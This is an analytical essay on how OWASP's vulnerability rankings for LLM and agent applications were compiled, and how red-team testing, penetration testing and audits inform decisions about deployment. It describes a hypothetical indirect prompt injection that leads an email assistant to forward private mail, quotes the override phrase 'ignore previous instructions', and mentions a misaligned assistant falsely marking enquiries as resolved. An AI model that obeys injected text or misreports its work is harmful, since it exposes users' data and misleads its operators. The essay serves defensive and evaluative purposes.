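# How industry vulnerability lists and commercial red-team services shape the safety of deployed AI

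## Risk lists, penetration tests and AI red teaming: the basic terms

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their evidence about safety from the computer-security industry. Security practitioners publish risk lists, which are ranked or numbered catalogues of security risks. The best known list for LLM products is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the nonprofit OWASP. Commercial firms attack the products for a fee and report what they find. Buyers, auditors, insurers and governments use the lists and test results to judge whether a product is safe.

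A company might give its sales staff an assistant that reads incoming email, answers questions about it, sends messages and changes entries in the customer database. The assistant is an LLM application, meaning a product that combines a large language model with ordinary software (here a mail server, a database, a login system and the code that joins them). It is also an agent, meaning that the model pursues a task over many steps and calls tools such as "send message" or "update record" to act on other systems. For example, when a salesperson types "deal with this morning's enquiries", the model reads eleven emails, updates four records and sends six replies.

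One of the eleven messages comes from a stranger and contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to forward the last twenty messages in the mailbox to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This injection is indirect because the attacker hid the instruction in content the model reads. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction.

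*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same case to explain how Microsoft's testers describe an attack. A scammer emails a hidden instruction to an assistant that summarises mail. The assistant has trouble telling its own instructions from the user's data, so it shows the user a malicious link, and clicking the link leaks data or installs malware. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what access they have and what they are trying to achieve. The threat model in the sales example requires little of the attacker, a stranger who has no account or password and needs only an address to write to.

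The damage depends on what the company has connected to the model. OWASP calls it "excessive agency" when a model is given more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. If the sales staff only wanted the model to draft replies, giving it the ability to send them is already excessive agency.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, such as one that looks up a customer by name. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database sets the command's structure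 before filling in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name.

A language model has no such blank, because the assistant's software joins the company's standing instructions, the salesperson's request and the text of the email into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to prioritize the company's instructions. Those measures help, but the model follows the markers only as a learned tendency, which nothing in the software enforces. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers may never be able to shut out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. His caution is warranted, because the conclusion is based on how current models work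 and doesn't prove that every possible design would be vulnerable.

David C prefers to describe the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a high-privilege program that someone with low privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only make the trick harder and limit what it achieves.

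Defences that only make prompt injection harder can still be evaded. Suppose a company installs a filter that blocks any email containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". An adaptive attacker, one who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, will use one of the countless other ways to word the phrase. A filter on wording is therefore weaker than a parameterised query, which holds up even against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

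Limiting the damage is more promising. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to forward the mailbox, so an assistant shouldn't have that right while it is reading a stranger's email. Ordinary code can enforce this whatever the model outputs. But the rule also prevents much of what the company bought the assistant to do, which is to answer strangers' enquiries and update records as it goes. David C suggests that if a company can't accept the remaining risk, the job may be a poor use for an LLM.

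### Vulnerability, risk, control and incident

People in the field use these terms loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists well over a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, one of which is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". The most common defines it as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its safeguards that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The assistant's vulnerability is that it may obey text in an email while also being able to send email.

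NIST defines *risk* as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood of the event. Two companies can run the same assistant with the same vulnerability and face very different risks if one assistant has access to a mailbox of lunch orders and the other to a mailbox of merger drafts. A tester can demonstrate the vulnerability in an afternoon, but this gives much less information about how many outsiders will try to exploit it, so the likelihood has to be estimated.

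A control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and can show to an auditor. This is slightly narrower than NIST's *security control*, which covers any prescribed safeguard or countermeasure. For example, the company might add code that holds every message to an outside address until a salesperson approves it. An incident is the event itself, such as the mailbox being sent out on Tuesday.

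The approval step also illustrates a testable requirement, meaning one that a tester or auditor can mark as met or not met: "The assistant sends nothing to an outside address without a person's approval." "The assistant resists prompt injection" is not yet testable, because it doesn't specify which attacks, how many attempts, or what counts as resisting.

These terms all tend to assume an outside attacker. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims its developers and users did not intend, without any such attacker. For example, the assistant, which its developers trained to clear enquiries, might start marking awkward ones as resolved even if nobody sends a hostile email. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for harm without malice, since their testers may imitate an ordinary user who stumbles on a fault, but their scheme still starts with a person who triggers the failure. A tester who plants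 hostile emails in the inbox could find every injection flaw in the assistant and still miss the enquiries it had wrongly closed.

### Four ways of examining the assistant

The company can commission several kinds of examination, and sales material often runs them together.

| | Who does it | With what access | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Security specialists, in-house or hired | Whatever the agreed rules allow, from the target's identity alone to its full source code | Exploitable flaws and the steps that reproduce them |
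| AI red teaming | Security testers, subject experts, members of the public or an attacking model | Usually the running model or product | Examples of harmful outputs or unsafe actions, often with a rate of success |
| Benchmark | Anyone who can run the model | Enough to submit a fixed set of inputs and record the outputs | A score that allows comparison between models |
| Audit | An independent party | Internal records, staff and systems as well as the product | A conclusion on whether claims hold and practices meet a standard |

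A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope and time, to find exploitable flaws. It is control CA-8 in the US government's catalogue of security controls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces the control's text, under which skilled testers go beyond automated scanning and imitate real adversaries, following rules of engagement that all parties accept beforehand. The text lists time, resources and skill as limits on the exercise. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes the usual levels of access. A black-box tester knows only what the target is, a white-box tester gets source code and network diagrams, and a grey-box tester gets something in between, such as an ordinary user's account. A grey-box tester given a salesperson's login would try to open another salesperson's customer records. Success would reveal a flaw that could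 also exist in a product without a language model.

The same page is a crosswalk, a table that maps the entries of one framework to those of another. It links CA-8 to more than sixty entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and labels every link "Protects". Each link records somebody's judgement that the two entries belong together, but it doesn't show whether any particular test was competent.

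AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or product for security flaws, harmful outputs or unsafe actions. The breadth of this definition causes confusion. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen system behaviour as well as misuse. Practitioners also differ on what the work involves. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at contract firms described simulating hackers to find bugs in networks and systems, while a risk manager compared the job to content moderation. A company that orders "an AI red team" for its assistant might therefore get an attack on the assistant's email tools, or a report on whether it can be provoked into saying something vile. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term from military war games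 through cybersecurity. It objects that the AI version has shrunk to hunting for technical flaws in models that are already built, when the original purpose was to criticise a plan early.

The line between AI red teaming and penetration testing is also blurred. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a separate OWASP project, treats conventional penetration testing as a different activity but later describes agent penetration tests that begin with prompt injection. It recommends combining the two, which seems right for the sales assistant, because the hidden line in the email and a badly protected database are parts of one attack. It also advises testers to report how often an attack works, since a model may refuse an instruction once and follow it on the next try. These reports therefore usually give an attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that a judge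 (a person, rule or model) counts as successful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated form of red teaming in which one model writes the attacks, the target answers and another model judges the results.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, which makes its scores easy to repeat and compare, but it covers only what its writers thought to ask. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, whereas a red team can look for new ones. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that red teaming can imitate real use in a way a static benchmark cannot. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, also separates the two activities, leaving red-team testing out of its best-practice document on evaluations. The document refers readers elsewhere for the added difficulties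 of testing agents.

An auditor does not have to attack anything. For the assistant, an auditor would ask whether the approval step was switched on all year, who could switch it off, and whether anyone fixed what the penetration testers found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much deeper audits of the developers of the most capable models, in which outsiders verify the developers' safety and security claims with access to model internals, governance records and staff. It also warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the way people use it keep changing.

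### OWASP and the first Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (the W originally stood for Web), publishes free guidance, tools and standards for secure software. Volunteers write most of it. OWASP says it has more than 250 local chapters and 275 active projects.

Mark Curphey announced the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) on a mailing list on 24 September 2001, in an email kept on OWASP's archived history page. When the project formally launched that November, he complained in *Announcement: The Open Web Application Security Project* (Curphey, 2001) that a vendor's "application security review" could be anything from a consultant pressing "scan now" to a reading of every line of code. Buyers of AI red teaming face much the same uncertainty today. Curphey also wrote that the project's aim was "definitely not to build the biggest list of problems".

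The OWASP Top 10, a list of web application vulnerabilities, began at a consultancy. Jeff Williams co-founded Aspect Security in April 2002 to sell application-security work, and found that government agencies were managing their security against the SANS Top 20. Williams recalls wishing for an equivalent for applications, and a small team at Aspect took the lead in drafting one. Williams posted the press release, *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (2003), on Sunday 12 January 2003 for release the next morning, and Webster (2003) reported the news that Tuesday in *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities*. The first Top 10 therefore dates from January 2003. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book by Steve Wilson, who began OWASP's list for language models, mistakenly dates it to 2001, when OWASP was founded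 but Aspect did not yet exist.

OWASP had commercial ties from the start. Williams writes that OWASP work let Aspect show its skills and led customers to contact the company, though Williams also made rules to stop vendors using OWASP to market their products. In the press release, Stephen Christey, who edited a national catalogue of software flaws at the research organisation MITRE, predicted that customers would use the list to hold vendors to a minimum standard. They did, and OWASP has since had to explain that the list is primarily an awareness document.

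### From a list to a decision

A vulnerability list might lead to a decision about the sales assistant in the following way. The company's security team finds prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for LLM applications. Someone turns the entry into a requirement that outgoing mail go through the approval step. A large customer writes the requirement into a contract, or an assessor checks it and issues a certificate. A testing firm spends two weeks attacking the assistant and reports that, say, 3 of 200 attempts succeeded. A manager reads "1.5 per cent" and decides whether the assistant goes live.

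In practice the order varies, and a certificate may depend on the test, but something can still be lost at each step. The people who wrote the list have never seen this company's database. The requirement covers outgoing mail but not altered records. The score depends on which 200 attacks the testers tried and on who judged them. By the time the manager reads it, the supplier may have replaced the assistant's underlying model.

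## How the OWASP ranking for language-model applications was compiled and revised, 2023 to 2026

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has had three full editions, published in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Security practitioners chose and ordered the entries in each, mainly by judgement and voting. In 2026 the project also counted recorded incidents, and a different risk ranked first in that count than in the vote.

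### The first list, 2023

Steve Wilson produced the first draft over one weekend in the spring of 2023. He was chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application-security tools. Its chief technology officer was Jeff Williams, whose team had drafted the first web Top 10. In the O'Reilly chapter, Wilson recalls collecting research papers and blog posts about attacks on language models and having ChatGPT summarise them. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list and asked for a Top 10 for language models in a similar format. He asked Williams for his opinion of the result without mentioning that ChatGPT had generated most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

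The ranking took its ten-entry length and the layout of its entries from OWASP's list for web applications. The length was not based on evidence about how many serious risks language models have.

The OWASP foundation approved the project in May, and a much larger group took over. According to OWASP, it had nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. They brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, then cut the list to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams worked on each entry's examples, attack scenarios and prevention advice, and the project released the drafts for public review. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* gives slightly different figures, with more than 45 proposals and a core team of 15.

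John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told the magazine that the team judged how critical each vulnerability was by its sophistication and its relevance to the way people use language models. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure Plugin Design came seventh because it only arises in products that have plugins (add-ons that let a model call other software).

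A rank in 2023 thus roughly measured how widely a weakness applied. That is useful to developers in general but can mislead a particular company. The sales assistant from the previous section can send email and edit a customer database, so a badly designed tool could hurt the company using it more than several weaknesses ranked above plugins. The 2023 ranking also couldn't reflect how often attackers exploited each weakness, because there were almost no attacks to count. Wilson has since said that the risks were purely theoretical at the time.

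The US Department of Health and Human Services referred to an unfinished version of the list, version 0.5, in a July 2023 advisory on AI and cybersecurity in health care.

### The 2025 edition

When the first edition came out, Wilson and Sotiropoulos expected the ten entries to stay the same and planned a version 2.0 for early 2024. A light revision, version 1.1, came first. The second full edition is called the 2025 edition, but its cover is dated 18 November 2024, as Eric (2026) noted in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a close reading for a Taiwanese IT site.

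By then the list of ten had changed a good deal, and two entries were new. System Prompt Leakage covers attackers extracting a developer's standing instructions to the model. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers flaws in the searchable text stores from which many products fetch passages for the model to read.

The 2025 list dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft as separate entries. Unbounded Consumption, which replaced Model Denial of Service, includes part of Model Theft. It covers crashing a service, running up its owner's bill and copying a model by querying it heavily. Excessive Agency covers much of the danger from plugins that can do too much. Overreliance became Misinformation, although the 2025 text still dealt mostly with users who trust fluent answers too readily. Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning, and Insecure Output Handling became Improper Output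 Handling.

Practitioners' judgement also decided this edition's order. Wilson told ReversingLabs, which sells software supply-chain security, that 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data "for it to really weigh into the decision making".

A ranking based on judgement can change a lot between editions. Denial of service ranked fourth in 2023, and the entry that succeeded it ranked tenth in the 2025 edition and sixth in 2026. Attackers' habits may have changed over those three years, but the wording of the entry and the group of people voting also changed, so the ranks alone can't show how much each contributed.

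Because OWASP labels entries by rank, the reshuffling also changes what each label means. "LLM07" meant Insecure Plugin Design in the 2023 edition, System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and Misinformation in 2026. A test report that says a product "passed LLM07" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the year. It can also be hard to tell which edition is current. Eric found that on 12 August 2026, more than a week after the new edition appeared on OWASP's resources page, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

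### What moved in 2026

OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to 3 August 2026. The ten topics stayed the same, but eight changed rank. The table gives the rank of each entry, or of its closest predecessor, in all three editions. The 2023 column lacks numbers 7 and 10, which belonged to Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft.

| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
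| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption (earlier Model Denial of Service) | 4 | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation (earlier Overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (earlier System Prompt Leakage) | none | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
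| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

The fullest public account of the 2026 edition is Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security scanners. Its summary of the ranks shows Unbounded Consumption rising four places, from tenth to sixth, and Excessive Agency rising three, from sixth to third, although the post calls Excessive Agency's rise the biggest on the list. ReversingLabs lists Misinformation and Unbounded Consumption in the opposite order for 2026, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* agrees with Invicti and with the table.

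Both rises in the ranking are related to agents. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, an AI security company, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including long reasoning, repeated calls to the model, outside queries and retries of failed steps. An attacker can therefore run up large costs with a single message, and an agent stuck in a loop can do the same without an attack.

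Excessive Agency rose in the ranking. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT services company, observes that OWASP added nothing notable to the entry and concludes that a danger people had already described has now shown up in practice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank. He argues that restricting an AI system's agency leaves a company less secure, because the system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument works best for agents whose job is repair. The sales assistant doesn't fix its own software, so taking away its power to send unapproved mail wouldn't leave any security gaps unrepaired.

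Improper Output Handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from second to tenth over the three editions. Its scope grew in 2026, when OWASP added output that can manipulate a programmer's terminal and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's reply. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". He may be right, but the entry could also have dropped if output handling had become safer while the other risks stayed the same. The lower rank doesn't mean that companies can safely stop checking outputs.

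Hidden Context Exposure is the only renamed entry. Besides the developer's standing instructions, it now covers descriptions of the model's tools, company policies fetched from a database, and anything else the model reads but the user doesn't see. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will discover all of this material, and therefore to keep passwords out of it.

### How OWASP combined the votes with incident records

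For the 2026 edition, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built automated classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The count excluded the other 1,075, about one in seven.

The vote then counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' collective judgement. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" where belief and evidence differed widely. This is a reasonable way to treat a new and imperfect dataset, but the same reasoning would support a two-to-one weighting just as well.

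If both sources use a common scale, the calculation is:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

An entry that scored lower than another in the vote can rank above it only if its lead in the incident data is more than three times its deficit in the vote.

In an illustration with invented numbers, both sources score each risk from 0 to 100. Prompt injection gets 95 in the vote and 10 in the incident data, while Sensitive Information Disclosure gets 80 and 50. With the vote weighted at 75% and the incident data at 25%, prompt injection leads by 73.75 to 72.5. To overcome its 15-point deficit in the vote, disclosure would need a lead of more than 45 points in the incident data, but it has only 40. Under equal weights, disclosure would lead by 65 to 52.5.

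The result also depends on whether OWASP combined scores or ranks. Invicti and ReversingLabs give the weights but don't say which OWASP combined, though the published results make a weighted average of ranks unlikely. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, so its incident rank was eleventh at best, and its average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, Sensitive Information Disclosure is the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. If this means it placed second in both, its average rank would be 2, and it should have come first, ahead of prompt injection.

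If voters put disclosure second, prompt injection could have come first on average rank only if disclosure was ninth or lower in the incident data. That would contradict OWASP's report of a close match. The project probably combined scores instead, or converted ranks to points in a way that gave prompt injection a large lead in the vote.

When scores are combined, the choice of scale matters as much as the weights. If voters rated every risk between 70 and 90 while incident scores ran from 0 to 100, the vote, with three-quarters of the weight, could separate two entries by at most 15 points. The incident data, with a quarter of the weight, could separate them by as much as 25. But if one category had so many records that all the others scored near zero, the data would have little effect on the order of those others. Readers can't tell how much the data influenced the 2026 order without seeing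 both sets of scores and how OWASP put them on one scale.

### Prompt injection and the "defense effect"

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the gap between the vote and the data on prompt injection. Security teams work so hard to stop injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which makes the danger look smaller than it is. OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

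Good defences can make incidents rare even when the underlying danger is serious. A town with strict fire codes and a good fire service may have few serious fires, but fire is still dangerous. However, a minor risk would also produce a low count, so the count alone isn't evidence that defences are keeping it low. OWASP's explanation also risks leaving a situation where no count could contradict the vote, since a high count would have confirmed that prompt injection belongs at the top, and OWASP takes the low count as a sign of good defences.

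Some other 2026 evidence fits poorly with the explanation that defences keep the number of injection incidents down. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet disclosure ranked high in the incident record. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

The Excessive Agency category raises a further difficulty. The dependable defence against prompt injection is to limit what a fooled model can do. If companies were doing this well, there should also be few incidents involving models with too much power, but OWASP says the damage is occurring with agents. OWASP's defenders could answer that filters catch most crude injections, while agents with too many permissions cause harm by misunderstanding ordinary requests. This is possible, but it also needs evidence.

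The way OWASP sorted the records could produce the same gap even if defenses had no effect. For example, the stranger's email that makes the sales assistant forward twenty private messages fits three categories. The attack used prompt injection, it worked because the assistant could send mail without approval (Excessive Agency), and it disclosed sensitive information. If a classifier gives each record one label based on the harm, it counts this attack as sensitive information disclosure and not as prompt injection.

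Eric describes OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks as a set of rings, with attackers' ways in on the outside, amplifiers such as Excessive Agency in the middle and the final harms at the centre. One attack can pass through all three rings, so a count depends heavily on which ring the classifier looks at.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, an independent study by Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), collected 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components from GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code. The advisories dated from January 2025 to January 2026. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 of the advisories about packages that were, or might be, tied to language models. They used the 2025 OWASP categories and could give each advisory more than one label.

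The three most common risk labels in the sample of 100 advisories were Supply Chain (44 per cent), Excessive Agency (20 per cent) and Prompt Injection (18 per cent). Thirty-seven per cent of the advisories had several labels. The difference between Excessive Agency and Prompt Injection was two advisories.

The study shows that prompt injection can appear often in public records when people read them closely and can assign each record more than one cause. This doesn't refute OWASP's count, because the two datasets differ. GitHub advisories concern flaws in shared code, which probably helps explain the high figure for Supply Chain.

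Shifat and colleagues also explain why a classifier might miss it. Advisories describe a flaw with a code from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, but they have no field for whether a language model was involved. One advisory in the study concerned spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. The weakness code correctly identified a flaw that let attackers run their own programs, but it did not show that the route to the flaw went through prompt templates and text generated by the model. A classifier that relied on the code would file the case as an ordinary software bug.

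The choice of databases also matters, because a vulnerability database lists weaknesses, usually in a named product, and may record a thousand attacks on the same weakness as one entry. Much of what OWASP calls incident data may therefore be vulnerability data, in the previous section's terms. Prompt injection fits such databases badly, since it comes from how models work and often involves no faulty line of code to report. Sotiropoulos said in 2023 that the main public system for numbering vulnerabilities would have to evolve to cover attacks written in ordinary language.

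Other collections define incidents much more broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers and red-team findings. It also has one entry for each type of attack in a popular scanning tool. The dataset had 7,725 entries at release, close to OWASP's 7,714, though the similar totals aren't evidence of a connection. Researchers demonstrate prompt injection very often, so a collection like this could easily rank it near the top. Prompt injection's rank therefore depends partly on what the collectors count as an incident.

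Finally, victims may not report prompt injection. A company may never notice that a hidden instruction caused a leak, or may fix the problem quietly. As with the defense effect, the true number of successful attacks is then higher than the public number. But the defense effect means that defenders' spending is working, whereas under-reporting means that attacks are succeeding without the public knowing.

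The following evidence would help to tell these explanations apart:

- The defense effect predicts many attempts and few successes at well-defended companies, and many more successes at comparable companies without defences. It also predicts that public incidents will cluster where defences are weak. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as a mostly undefended route, so successful attacks should be piling up there.
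- Under-reporting predicts that prompt injection makes up a larger share of confidential cases, such as those handled by insurers and incident-response firms, than of public ones.
- If classification is the cause, prompt injection should rise sharply when people relabel the records by hand and note the way in separately from the harm. A random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate a share of about 18 per cent to within roughly four points.
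- If the choice of databases is the cause, prompt injection's rank should differ greatly from one source to another.

OWASP could run the last two checks on records it already has. Until someone does, classification and the choice of databases look like better explanations than the defense effect, because there is direct evidence that both can hide prompt injection. The defense effect may still explain part of the gap.

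Prompt injection may still belong in first place. Every product that reads outside text is exposed to it, and it has no complete fix. These are good reasons for a high rank, and they don't depend on an estimate of how many attacks defenders have prevented.

### Why voters and records disagree about misinformation

Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in the 2025 edition.

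OWASP thinks the voters' views are out of date. When people used language models mainly as chatbots, a wrong answer did little harm unless someone believed it, but an agent can act on its own wrong answer. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that urgently reports a security flaw that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. An AI sales assistant might misread a price list and send a customer a binding quote at half the proper price.

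This argument is convincing about where the risk is heading, but less so as an explanation of the incident count, because many of the records could still come from old-fashioned chatbot errors. OWASP could check by separating the cases in which software acted on the false output from those in which a person did. If the argument is right, the software cases should be numerous and increasing.

The breadth of the misinformation category may matter more. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Almost any consequential mistake by a language model qualifies. Prompt injection is narrower because it requires an input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A broad category will include more records than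 a narrow one, even if the typical case is less serious.

Misinformation is also easy for outsiders to see. Anyone who receives a false answer can take a screenshot, and a court can point out an invented citation in a public ruling. The victim of a data theft may have only a log file as evidence and may have a reason to keep it private. Records of false answers are likely to come mostly from the database of AI harms, since a false answer doesn't usually involve a software flaw that someone could register. Misinformation's rank would then depend on how many of the 7,714 records came from that database. Classifiers might also have counted deliberate deception, such as fake videos, as misinformation, although the entry is about models that get things wrong. A breakdown by source and a hand check of the misinformation cases would test both possibilities.

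The vote and the incident databases may measure different things. Patel told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and work on, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. Misinformation needs no attacker, and most security practitioners spend their careers thinking about attackers. They could know that models often make mistakes and still rank misinformation low because they consider it someone else's job. Asking voters to rate frequency, severity and relevance to security separately would show whether this is the reason.

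If it is, a company can't take the low vote as reassurance, because a wrong quote does the same harm whichever department is responsible. A count of records has the opposite weakness, since it gives three wasted hours the same weight as the theft of a customer database. A manager deciding whether to launch the assistant must combine likelihood with damage, and neither method does this.

### Who votes and who pays

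OWASP (2026) announced in September that the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the list, had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn. It credited "hundreds" of experts with contributing to the 2026 edition, so three-quarters of the weight in the ranking comes from a group far smaller than the project's membership.

OWASP said the 2023 team's contributors came from AI companies, security companies, software vendors, large cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. Most of these organisations build or sell technology. Hospitals, banks, retailers and others that mainly buy AI products aren't listed as a category, and neither are the people whose data the products handle. Some contributors may well have worked for such organisations, but volunteers tend to come from employers who let them work on the project during working hours. Many security companies benefit from allowing this because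 it builds their reputation with customers.

Security companies also help pay for the project. The September announcement introduced F5 and WitnessAI as Gold Sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver Sponsors. F5 sells products that manage and protect application traffic, WitnessAI sells controls on companies' use of AI, Evoke secures AI agents, and Mondoo finds and manages vulnerabilities.

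Trend Micro, a large security vendor, is also a Gold Sponsor, and its guide to the list shows how sponsors can benefit. *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* describes the ten risks and their remedies, then has a section headed "Strengthening LLM Security with Trend Micro". Wilson has moved to Exabeam, another security company, as chief AI and product officer, and sits on the project's board.

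The project also publishes a directory of AI security products, with a view for red teaming. The same organisation ranks the risks, takes money from companies that sell protection against them, and helps buyers find such companies.

This gives sponsors an interest in a list that makes AI security look urgent and has entries that match their products. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, welcomed Excessive Agency's new rank in the September announcement and said it "tells enterprises where to start". He may have been right to welcome it, since Excessive Agency also ranked high in the hand-labelled GitHub advisories.

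There is no public evidence that a sponsor has bought or altered a rank. OWASP's main advice for 2026 is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when a model is fooled, and the cheapest way to do this is to remove permissions, which requires no new product. Influence is more likely to come from the voters' own work. People who sell or build defences against attackers will notice the risks those defences address, and may sincerely vote for those risks. The low vote for Misinformation fits this pattern, but it also fits several other explanations.

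OWASP has a strong case for open participation. Anyone can contribute, the documents are free, and the public can review them. Practitioners who attack and defend these products daily often know about a weakness long before it reaches a database, and in 2023 nobody else had organised that knowledge for developers. Jason Rebholz, Evoke's chief executive, recalls that OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he began working on agent security. A closed committee would have moved more slowly and could have had conflicts of interest that were harder to see. Having hundreds of voters also makes it hard for any one company to control the outcome.

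Openness protects less well against a bias that most participants share. OWASP could measure that bias by publishing separate results for voters from security vendors, AI developers, buyers and academia. If all four groups ranked the same risks at the top, the sponsors' commercial interests would matter much less. If only the vendors ranked a risk highly, buyers could give it less weight.

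## The separate OWASP list for AI agents

OWASP (2025) published a second ranking, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, eight months before the third edition of the LLM list. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the project's Agentic Security Initiative. The LLM list covers a model as one component of a product, taking in text and returning text for software or a person to use, whereas the agent list covers a model that acts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide from the security company Akto, applies the agent list to systems with goals, tools, delegated permissions, memory, and coordination with other agents.

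The LLM list already had an entry for Excessive Agency, but project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that they felt they had to "go deeper". Steve Wilson said in the announcement that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year and had revealed a different class of threats. He added that OWASP would keep updating the LLM list.

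The two lists overlap. The attack on the sales assistant would fall under Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency on the LLM list, and under Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse on the agent list. The agent list also covers dangers that don't show up in a single exchange. For example, the hidden line might enter the assistant's memory and redirect it a week later, or the assistant might pass the line to a second agent that pays invoices.

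### How OWASP made the list

OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, and describes more than a year of research and review. The launch post puts the number of contributors in the "hundreds". The contributors could build on earlier OWASP work, beginning with a catalogue of agent threats from February 2025.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck hosted by NIST, lists participants in a large public consultation. They include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, as well as the bank JPMorgan, the aircraft maker Airbus, the insurance broker Marsh and the pest-control company Rentokil. Companies that mainly buy AI products therefore had a visible part in developing the agent list, which is an improvement on the first LLM team as OWASP described it.

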